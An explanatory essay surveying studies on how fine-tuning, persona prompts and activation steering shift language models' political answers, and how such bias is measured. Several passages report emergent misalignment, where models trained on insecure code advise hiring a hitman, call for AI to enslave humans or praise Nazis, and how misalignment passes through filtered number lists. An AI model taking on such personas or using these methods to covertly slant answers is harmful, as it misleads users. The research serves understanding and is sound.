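Someone tuning a model's politics may want a more specific position than "left" or "right". Paschalides and colleagues tried to train five positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. Neighbouring positions often share a goal and differ over how far or how fast to go. In their example, the progressive-left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the left-wing position is to move to renewable energy over a decade.

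The training data included real politicians' statements. Each politician's place on the scale depended on the bills he or she had sponsored or co-sponsored in Congress. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as personal opinions and added matching questions. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished". In other exercises, the models ranked statements by how well they fitted a position and filled gaps in party manifestos. Each model first learned a broad side of the scale, and the models for the four positions outside the centre then learned a narrower version of that side.

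Paschalides and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, which they told to take a given position. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centrist versions were 2.4 points apart with instructions and 7.4 points apart with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the progressive-left and left-wing versions were still only about one point apart, and the two right-wing versions were about two points apart. Both gaps could be due to chance. Fine-tuning clearly moved the models to the intended side of the scale, but it was much less reliable at putting them in the intended position on that side.

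In a second test, Paschalides and colleagues asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills and compared the answers with the choices of real legislators. Across three models and five positions, fine-tuning brought the model closer to the legislators it was meant to resemble in eight cases and moved it further away in seven. These scores don't support the paper's claim that fine-tuning consistently did better than instructions on this test.

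On a scale from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right), real progressive-left legislators averaged 0.11, while the fine-tuned progressive-left models scored between 0.23 and 0.26, close to the left-wing group's average of 0.25. Fine-tuning had moved these models further left on a questionnaire but made their choices on bills more moderate than instructions had. A developer who checked only the models' stated values would have missed that moderation.

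### Losing the habit of declining

Training on opinions also changes how often a model gives one. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the very small Llama-3.2-1B on American liberal or conservative material. They then asked for open-ended responses to 105 political statements, repeating each statement 105 times, and used another model to sort the responses into levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

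The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time. After fine-tuning, the left-leaning version did so 0.42% of the time and the right-leaning version 1.66%. The original Llama model avoided a position in 55% of its responses, and its retrained versions did so in 4% and 13%. This was a pilot study, and a model judged which responses counted as avoidance, but classification errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

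When every example answer in supervised fine-tuning takes a side, the model becomes less reticent, because each example makes it slightly less likely to decline to take one, whichever side the answer favors. A developer who wants a conservative model that still stays out of some arguments would need to include examples of it declining.

The result also changes how to read Chen and colleagues' "before" figures. Their test prompt told the models to give an answer that reflected a distinct political position, so the figures show which position GPT-3.5 chose when told to choose. Wachter and colleagues found that the same family of models mostly avoided choosing when it had the option. The shifts Chen and colleagues found are real, but an ordinary user of GPT-3.5 would not have seen such a partisan model before the training.

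None of these three studies retrained a model released after 2024, and the largest model of known size that they gave new opinions had 13 billion weights. Developers still train current models with example answers and rewards, so the mechanism is the same. But these experiments leave open how many examples a current flagship model would need and how far new opinions on one topic would spread to others.

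### Changing the answers with a persona

A developer can also get different opinions from the same weights, most simply by telling the model who it is supposed to be. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass test while playing each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism.

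Most of these characters gave left-libertarian answers, as the models did without a character. But their answers varied, and in two model families they varied more in the larger model. The characters played by Llama-3.1-8B covered 35% of the political compass, while those played by Llama-3.1-70B covered 49%. Characters connected with business tended to be further right on economic questions, and those connected with history further left. Some of the descriptions also contained political hints, so occupation may not fully explain these differences.

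Bernardelle and colleagues then added a label to each description, either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian". The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. The three models with at least 70 billion weights moved between 4.7 and 5.6 points to the right on the economic scale and around 7 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale. The left-libertarian label moved the same models less than 2 points to the left on the economic scale, perhaps because they were already close to that position.

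The left-libertarian label moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics, one of them by 2.8 points. The word "libertarian" may be responsible, since Americans usually associate it with free markets. A label can have a different effect on a model from the one its writer intended. Training on a file of answers leaves less room for this problem.

Instructions appear to have had a much stronger effect in Bernardelle and colleagues' study than in Paschalides and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is that Paschalides and colleagues used base models, which had not learned to follow instructions well, while Bernardelle and colleagues used models that had. A short label can apparently shift a large chat model's answers about as much as fine-tuning shifted the answers of small models. This fits the evidence from Grok, whose answers shifted when *New York Times* reporters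 changed only the system prompt.

Bernardelle and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a commercial model from November 2025, with 100 of the characters. The labels shifted its answers in the expected directions, and the right-authoritarian label had the larger effect. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that newer models can still change their political answers a great deal when instructed to play a character.

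### Adjusting the model's attention

The other method that leaves the weights alone changes the model's internal activity. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) measured the political views of seven open models in 14 languages, then tried to shift those of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish.

They worked on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Gurgurov and colleagues fed the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and checked how well the activity of each head distinguished the two. The best head alone was enough to identify the side correctly 90% of the time. They selected the 256 most informative heads and calculated each one's average activity for liberal texts and for conservative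 texts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and while the model was answering, they pushed each head's output along it:

new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here v is the direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and α is the strength of the push. With α set to 25, the researchers shifted each head's output by 25 times its usual variation.

In English, the model's answers moved towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions calculated from English texts also shifted the answers in the other four languages, so the model's representation of political leaning must be at least partly shared between languages. A developer would not need to collect slanted texts in every language.

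Outside English, however, the push often made the model's answers unusable. At the same strength, pushing the model towards liberal answers in Turkish raised the number of statements without a usable answer from fewer than one to about 33 of 62. Pushing it towards conservative answers in Romanian raised the number from about 3 to 26. A political score calculated from the remaining answers is much less informative, because the model might have answered the other statements differently. In English the average number of unusable answers never rose above two, so a developer who tested the adjustment only in English would have thought it had almost no side effects.

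## Why does a narrow slant spread to unrelated subjects?

Chen and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5's answers about guns by training it on answers about race, but those training answers were openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested training data that a company might use without concern, and opinions still spread to subjects the data didn't cover.

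### Two hundred answers about economics

The researchers began with 200 questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and prepared three sets of answers in dry academic prose. On the tax base, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favours progressive taxes on capital and wealth, and the balanced answer sets out the trade-offs. An economist could defend any of the three. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

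To measure the result, Graham and colleagues had a language model score answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the average score after training minus the average before, so −0.20 means a move of a fifth of the scale to the right. They use "breadth" to mean the range of subjects with a shift too large to attribute to chance. The models trained on slanted answers shifted in the expected direction on all ten political and cultural subjects, four of which are shown in the table.

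| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Training had not simply made the models incoherent. Their scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, and their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

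A judge model can have its own slant, so Graham and colleagues also asked the models 159 questions, each with a right-leaning and a left-leaning option, and counted their choices. The right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time and the left-trained model 84%. The change looks smaller in a third test, which used Pew survey questions. GPT-4.1's answers were somewhat closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' before right-leaning training, and about equally close to both afterward.

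Some of the answers were still extreme. The researchers asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The judge rated none of the original model's answers as extreme, but it gave that rating to 28% of the right-trained model's answers, including 70% of those about Jewish people. Some of these labels are debatable. The paper's examples of extreme output include the claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, which some economists defend, and claims about inherited differences between races, which very few would. Only 1% of the left-trained model's answers were rated extreme, but most of the eight questions concern ethnic groups, sex or gay marriage, where right-wing extremism shows up more readily. When the researchers asked that model to make the best case for violent revolution, it argued that nonviolent movements often achieve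 only symbolic gains.

The balanced model also shifted to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. A simpler explanation may be that the balanced answers pulled a slightly left-leaning model to the centre. On economics questions kept out of the training set, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 before training and 0.50 afterwards, the exact middle of the scale. The balanced model is arguably a fairer baseline than the original GPT-4.1 for the right-leaning and left-leaning models. Measured from that baseline, the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by 0.15 and the left-leaning ones by about 0.25.

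Tone also made a large difference. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style but kept the content the same, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and the rate of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%. The model had evidently learned from the academic tone of the original answers as well as from their arguments.

### Five examples in a prompt

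Training might only bring out associations that GPT-4.1 already had. If so, a few examples in the prompt should produce similar opinions without any change to the weights. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers in the original model's system prompt, along with an instruction to keep the same perspective on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. They use "amplification" to mean how much further the fine-tuned model shifted than the prompted one.

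Five right-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers to new economics questions by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples shifted answers by about 0.15, roughly three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning, while right-leaning examples produced almost no shift. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved answers 0.07 to the left, whereas fine-tuning had moved them 0.28 to the right.

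Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompt as an easy way to preview what fine-tuning will do, but warn that fine-tuning may shift a model's answers on subjects the prompt doesn't affect. The prompt would have been a good preview for the left-leaning data, but for the right-leaning data it would have given a developer no reason to worry about crime, the subject on which the trained model moved furthest in the main test. The prompt also used only five examples, whereas fine-tuning used 200, each repeated four times, so some of the amplification may come from the amount of material rather than from changing the weights.

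### Files that a company might really use

Companies have little reason to train a model to argue about optimal taxation, so the researchers also built training files that resemble commercial ones. One contains 50 workplace questions with answers in the voice of a human resources consultant. When asked about making everyone return to the office five days a week, the consultant warns that such rules burden carers and disabled employees and suggests deciding team by team. A model trained on this file shifted left by an average of 0.15 across the same unrelated subjects.

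Graham and colleagues put this at about 90% of the effect of left-leaning economics, using an average of 0.17 for the economics effect. Elsewhere they give that average as 0.20, which would make the figure 75%. Both percentages are high for 50 examples. But the file is more political than "workplace policy" suggests, since its answers on pronouns and on why women leave a company take sides in current political arguments. A file of 62 questions about finance, on subjects such as pricing and revenue forecasts, is a better test of dull material. Its right-leaning and left-leaning versions still produced 73% and 78% of the effect of the academic answers.

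Mixing in neutral data reduced the shift, but more in the right-trained model than in the left-trained one. When the researchers added 200 ordinary answers about programming and productivity to each economics file, the left-trained model kept about half its shift and still leaned left on all ten subjects. The right-trained model kept very little, with a clear shift only on the environment and science. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's own leftward lean works against right-leaning data, so dilution weakens that data's effect more. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 slanted examples still had a substantial effect when they made up only 2% of a file, so the share of neutral data is probably a poor guide to safety.

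The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it 0.04 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones moved it 0.09 to the left. Balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, more than the right-leaning answers did, so the rightward shift on this test can't be attributed to the slant of the data. The result was clearer on the test with two options, where Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

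The paper reports several limits. The researchers chose the subjects by hand, so they could not detect a shift on any they had not thought of. They tried only one remedy and did not study reasoning models or training by reward.

### Country music, sports teams and old bird names

The training data need not discuss policy for a slant to spread. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about musical taste, with answers from an imagined conservative who prefers country music to hip-hop and wants children to hear lyrics "that aren't filthy". The model's answers on criminal justice shifted 0.30 to the right, nearly as far as after the economics training. It gave extreme answers to the eight open questions 51% of the time.

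Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tried something similar and got a different result. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, on about 100 examples each. Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, followed by a team name as the answer. The answers were teams from the American South for one copy and teams from coastal states for the other. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and he registered his nine test questions in advance.

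The prediction failed. Both copies moved a long way from the original on several questions, but they moved together and in no consistent political direction. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms and of abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0 out of 9, while the original rated it at 5. When Terry asked them to explain their ratings, some answers made no sense. One copy that had given gay marriage a 1 wrote that its response "should have been a 9".

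Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, since every training example states a preference and the original model usually denies having any. This fits Wachter and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models largely stop declining to take a position. Terry also thinks some of the variation may be noise from models that had become less coherent. Graham and colleagues cite Terry for the claim that training on sports preferences shifts political beliefs. The training did shift them, but this is poor evidence that a slant spreads, because the outcome had no slant.

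Country music may have worked where Southern football did not because the music answers contain reasons and a recognisable voice. The football answers only list team names, and 99 favourite teams is unrealistic for one fan. Several Southern states also have a coast, and Terry does not explain which file their teams went in, so the two files may have been less distinct than he intended.

Harmless data can still suggest a definite identity. Terry describes a 2025 experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, who trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Outdated bird names reveal much about when a writer lived, even though they are neither political nor harmfully wrong.

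### Insecure code

The best-known case of spreading involves computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without comment. In one example, the code copies a file as requested but lets anyone change the copy.

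The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as it was trained to do. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one such model suggested hiring a hitman. Others declared that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, or praised Nazi ideology. Across eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after training and never before it. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers chose the eight questions because they might bring out the behaviour, so the rates of harmful answers should not be read as rates in everyday use.

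They also trained models on three comparison files:

- Secure code in answer to the same requests did not make a model broadly harmful, so training on code was not the cause.
- Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests produced a model that complied with such requests but did not volunteer harm elsewhere. The insecure-code models mostly did the reverse. They went on refusing openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones.
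- The same insecure code, after a user had asked for it openly, for example to teach a class about security, did not produce the effect either.

The last comparison is the most informative because the assistant's code was identical and only the user's request differed. The request changed what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, but supplying one for a class is helpful. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of the examples.

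### Guessing who is speaking

These results suggest a common explanation, in line with Marks and colleagues' account of the assistant as one persona among many. On this explanation, the answers used in fine-tuning are evidence about the assistant's character, and the model then answers other questions as that character would. Similarly, a reader who has seen a few dozen dry arguments for lower taxes could make a fair guess at the writer's views on prisons.

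A toy calculation shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is a partisan conservative. Suppose also that each training answer is 1.05 times as likely to come from such a person as from the usual assistant. No single answer would look suspicious to someone checking the file. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by 1.05 for every example:

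odds after n examples = (1 / 99) × 1.05ⁿ

The probability is only 1.3% after five examples, but it rises to about 10% after 50, 57% after 100, and 99% after 200. A slant that would go unnoticed in a prompt can therefore dominate after a few hundred training examples.

The calculation is an idealisation, because fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian. The network doesn't store a list of characters with a probability for each. Strengthening a whole character is just one change that makes all the example answers more likely. A Bayesian reasoner would also learn nothing from rereading the same file, but Graham and colleagues trained on each file four times, and each pass changed the weights further. The figure of 1.05 is also made up. The human resources file had a large effect with only 50 examples. To reach 99% with so few, each example would have to be about 1.2 times as likely under the partisan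 character, which is a small difference for an answer a paragraph long.

The explanation accounts for some odd details in Graham and colleagues' results. One model, trained on the views of a snobbish classical music professor, moved to the right on personal relationships but to the left on the environment, which fits the character better than a general shift to the right would. The model trained on right-leaning economics would discuss race and intelligence in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. Another, trained on pseudoscientific food safety advice, accepted almost any claim that challenged mainstream opinion, whether from the left or the right.

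### Evidence from inside the models

Observations like these are suggestive, but it is easy to invent a character to fit almost any pattern of answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

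Researchers ran the same 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice or insecure code, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model to see which ones made its answers harmful. Ten stood out, and weakening those ten in the retrained models made their answers less harmful. The one with the strongest effect was most active on web text that quoted morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comic villain, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others are associated with sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

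The experiment gives the persona explanation causal support, because the researchers changed the feature directly and the answers changed with it. However, they had searched for features that make a model harmful, so they were bound to find some if any existed. The same feature also became active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad training data, which is more convincing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting the persona pattern from a model before any harmful training and using random patterns of the same size as a control. This makes it less likely that the training created the pattern from nothing.

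Wang and colleagues found two other signs of a persona. They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding bad answers instead of showing it examples. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly harmful, which suggests that it already contained a suitable character for the training to select. The trained model's written reasoning also sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

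Different training files activated different features and led to different kinds of harm, so the idea of a single evil character is too simple. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to give sarcastic and absurd answers, while those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features that changed had no visible connection with good or bad behaviour. Among those that did, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became weaker. Wang and colleagues themselves call personas only a "plausible explanation".

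The evidence above concerns harmful models, and there is less of it for political ones. Graham and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who identified "general political neurons" that connect a model's positions on different topics. Graham and colleagues leave to future research whether one hidden identity explains the spread from economics to crime.

### Other explanations

Fine-tuning seems to do more than wear away a model's earlier training and expose bad behaviour underneath, because the effect also appears in base models, which have no assistant training to lose. Betley and colleagues found that a base model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers at a higher rate than the chat version, although they had to put the questions inside a programming task to get an answer at all. Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.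 Loss of earlier training also can't explain why GPT-4.1, which already leaned left, moved further left after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics.

Erosion of earlier training may still have contributed to the rightward shifts, since the weaker features for refusal and for the assistant's identity look like a loss of that training. But if the earlier training is gone, it returns surprisingly easily. Wang and colleagues brought a model trained on insecure code back to nearly harmless answers with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, though it was unrelated to code.

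Imitation of style is harder to separate from the persona explanation. The effect of tone on the economics results is one reason to take it seriously, and Graham and colleagues found a stronger one in their files on food safety. One file gave accurate advice in the language of a wellness magazine, with talk of wholesome food and contamination. A model trained on it became much more credulous about health and pushed back less firmly when users described dangerous delusions or plans. The training answers were accurate, so their style must have caused these changes.

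Style alone cannot explain all the results. The economics training also changed single-letter answers, which leave no room for style. The insecure code had the same style whether or not the user had asked for it. Style is more likely one of the clues to character. For example, a person who writes like a wellness magazine is probably more open to crystal healing than one who writes like a food inspector.

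Simple word association probably explains at least one result. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The models trained on right-leaning economics chose right and clockwise more often than those trained on left-leaning economics. Conservatives aren't known to prefer right turns, so the most natural explanation is that "right" has two meanings and training on one affected the other. The models showed no shift on questions about east and west.

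*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. The assistant would then become erratic, whereas the persona explanation says it takes on a different character. Damage of this kind fits Terry's incoherent sports fans quite well. It also fits a finding by Wang and colleagues, who trained models on wrong answers written by people instead of by other models. Those models became broadly harmful only if they were also slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. The explanation fits the economics models poorly, since they stayed coherent and could still do arithmetic. The paper proposes testing it by training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its other characters as they were. If the assistant still turned harmful, this damage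 could not be the whole cause.

Lists of numbers are the hardest case for the persona explanation. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, asked it to continue number sequences, and trained a second model on the results. The second model showed some misalignment, which the persona explanation can easily account for because the lists were full of numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a similar experiment in which a model misaligned by insecure code wrote the lists, and 34 such numbers were filtered out. Training on the filtered lists could still cause misalignment. No human reader could guess a character from the remaining numbers, so either the lists contain clues that only a network can use, or some of the spread happens without anything like a guess about the speaker.

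### Does this explain Grok's posts?

Graham and colleagues list Grok's July 2025 posts among the failures that show how fragile control over a model is, and Anthropic has described the "MechaHitler" episode as a change of personality. The episode only partly matches these experiments, because xAI attributed it to the prompt, which would mean that nothing had spread through training.

A prompt can still give a model evidence about who is speaking. The restored lines described someone unafraid to offend, and the threads contained other people's posts for that person to fit in with. If the network continued the text as such a person would, antisemitic posts were a likely result, even though none of the lines called for them. Evidence also suggests that reading can shift a model's opinions without retraining. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gave models, including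 Grok 4, political texts to read and found that their stated beliefs moved towards the views in the texts. Hiding the sentences most relevant to the test questions did not consistently reduce the shift, so the models were not just repeating arguments they had read.

Other findings suggest that a narrow slant does not always spread. Examples of insecure code in a prompt do not make GPT-4.1 broadly harmful, and Graham and colleagues think its safety training is part of the reason. When they described a character in the system prompt, the model's tone changed a great deal, but its ideology changed less coherently. Grok's attacks on both sides of Polish politics look somewhat similar, with a strong tone but no consistent set of views.

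xAI's own explanation, that Grok mirrored the threads, is also simpler, because it does not require the model to have settled on a character. To tell the two apart, xAI could have put the three lines in front of neutral questions with no thread attached. If Grok had still praised Hitler, mirroring could not have been the reason. The Nazi references that came without any prompting from users hint that a character was involved, but xAI published no such test.

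## How can a chatbot's political slant be measured?

David Rozado used the Political Compass to test Grok in December 2023, and several of the studies of retrained models used it too. The test is the easiest way to score a chatbot's politics, but the score is often misleading.

### The Political Compass

The test consists of 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one. The test's website then calculates an economic score and a social score. Its formula is secret, so researchers don't know how much any one statement counts.

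The test doesn't let respondents decline to answer, so it assigns an opinion even to a reticent model like the original GPT-3.5. A neutral option doesn't solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues point to research on human respondents suggesting that a middle category such as "maybe" is ambiguous, so it is a poor substitute for an explicit option not to answer. They also cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models gave substantively different answers when forced to use the Political Compass format than when they could write freely.

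The wording of the instructions also matters. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open models, using ten versions of the instructions and varying technical settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. The settings made very little difference, but the wording strongly affected the economic scores. A person's politics would not normally change because a questionnaire began with "Choose one of the following options" instead of a similar phrase.

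Kamal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on eight datasets. Four contained a lot of political text and four were meant to be politically neutral. If the test measures political views, the neutral data should have left the scores roughly unchanged. But the neutral data changed the social score significantly in 15 of 16 cases, compared with 13 of 16 for the political data. Each kind of data changed the economic score significantly in 11 of 16 cases. The researchers found similar results with 8 Values, another popular questionnaire.

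A model's score on the Political Compass can move after retraining even if nobody trained it on politics. This weakens any study that reports only scores from before and after retraining. It weakens Chen and colleagues' work less, because a general effect of fine-tuning cannot explain why their left-trained and right-trained models moved in opposite directions. Kamal and colleagues were also testing whether political text moves scores more than neutral text does, not whether one-sided text moves them towards its own side.

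Questionnaires remain popular because they are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Danish researchers in early 2026 asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which help voters find politicians who agree with them. Using statements from a country's own elections makes the reference point clear, but the models still have to take positions on a list of statements.

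### Separating silence from opinion

Wachter and colleagues tried to repair the questionnaire by collecting open-ended responses and analysing refusals and opinions separately. For refusals, they used a formula from educational testing, where it normally predicts whether a pupil will get a question right:

chance of declining = exp(a × (θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, b is the level of θ at which it would decline this statement half the time, and a is how sharply the statement separates models. If a model's θ is 2 points above b, it declines 88% of the time when a is 1 and 98% when a is 2. A similar calculation then estimates how far left or right the model leans when it does answer.

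The scale built by Wachter and colleagues gives more weight to statements that reveal a model's slant than to statements every model treats alike. It also keeps a model that rarely gives an opinion from looking like a committed partisan. But they calibrated the scale with their American liberal and conservative models, so it would need rebuilding for other countries. They also warn that language models used as judges often lack validation, yet they relied on one to sort the responses.

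### Making the same request from both sides

Most people ask a chatbot to explain something or help them write something, and never ask it to rate its agreement with a statement. A slant can show up in how well it does these tasks. In a paired-prompt test, researchers make the same request once from each political side and compare the replies.

Suppose the first request is for a short essay arguing that the law should require a background check for every gun sale, and the second is for an essay arguing that it should not. A made-up pair of replies might look like this:

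| | Essay for the checks | Essay against the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to write it | No | No |
| Separate arguments | 4 | 2 |
| Sentences | 20 | 16 |
| Sentences that undercut the case | 1 | 4 |

The model complied both times, so counting refusals would not reveal a problem. But it gave the first user twice as many arguments, and 25% of the second essay undercut the case it was supposed to make, compared with 5% of the first. A judge would mark this pair as uneven, with a hedging gap of 20 percentage points in favour of background checks.

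One pair proves little, because one side of that issue may have better arguments, so researchers use many pairs on many subjects. If the hedging gap favours the left on half of them and the right on the other half, the model is probably just inconsistent, but if nearly all the gaps favour the same side, it has a slant. The percentage of "even" pairs doesn't show this difference, so a good report should also give the direction of the uneven ones.

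Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%. Two Claude models scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic also counted refusals and checked whether replies acknowledged opposing views. Refusals have to be counted separately because a model that declines both requests in every pair treats the two sides identically without helping either.

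Llama 4's score seems to conflict with Meta's announcement that the model showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did. The two companies used different tests, and probably different versions of Grok, so Meta's claim could still have been true on its own test. The discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on a developer's description of its own model.

OpenAI's test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, intensifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses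 show signs of bias.

### Developers as their own examiners

Both companies chose the topics, the faults to look for and the judge, and either could have withheld a bad result. Anthropic published a ranking in which two competitors ranked above its own models, so it evidently didn't tune the test until Claude won. But it may still have tested for a kind of even-handedness that it was already training Claude to have. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

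The choice of judge is another problem, because a model judge may share the slant of the model it is grading. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade the replies. In the example above, a left-leaning judge might treat the four undercutting sentences as useful context and mark the pair as even. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, and its grades mostly matched. That makes simple favouritism towards Claude less likely, but GPT-5 may well share some of Claude's political assumptions. The top four models' scores are so close that a different judge could easily change their order.

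A stronger check would be to have people from both parties grade a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford did something similar when they asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. Most people preferred neutral answers, even to answers that matched their own party's position. Public perception gives this method a clear reference point, but the public can be wrong about what the evidence supports.

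### The *Washington Post* asks for thirty words

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study to newer models. The more than two dozen questions covered subjects such as the death penalty, taxes and the electoral college. The newspaper used the models' APIs and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

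The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists how often each model gave only left-leaning positions:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college, and it took an exclusively right-leaning position only once. Grok gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, did worst by its maker's own standard. Gab advertises Arya as built on "conservative principles", but the model gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

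To make the scoring reliable, the newspaper put each question to each model five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort the answers as well. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. The high agreement means the categories were clear, but the reporter and the model could still have had the same blind spots. The *Post* disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

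The 30-word limit is a more serious weakness. It is hard to present two sides of an argument about health care in 30 words, and a model that would have added the other side in its third sentence had no room to. The original study used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini still gave both sides 93% of the time. The limit may have raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but it can't explain why they were so much higher than Gemini's.

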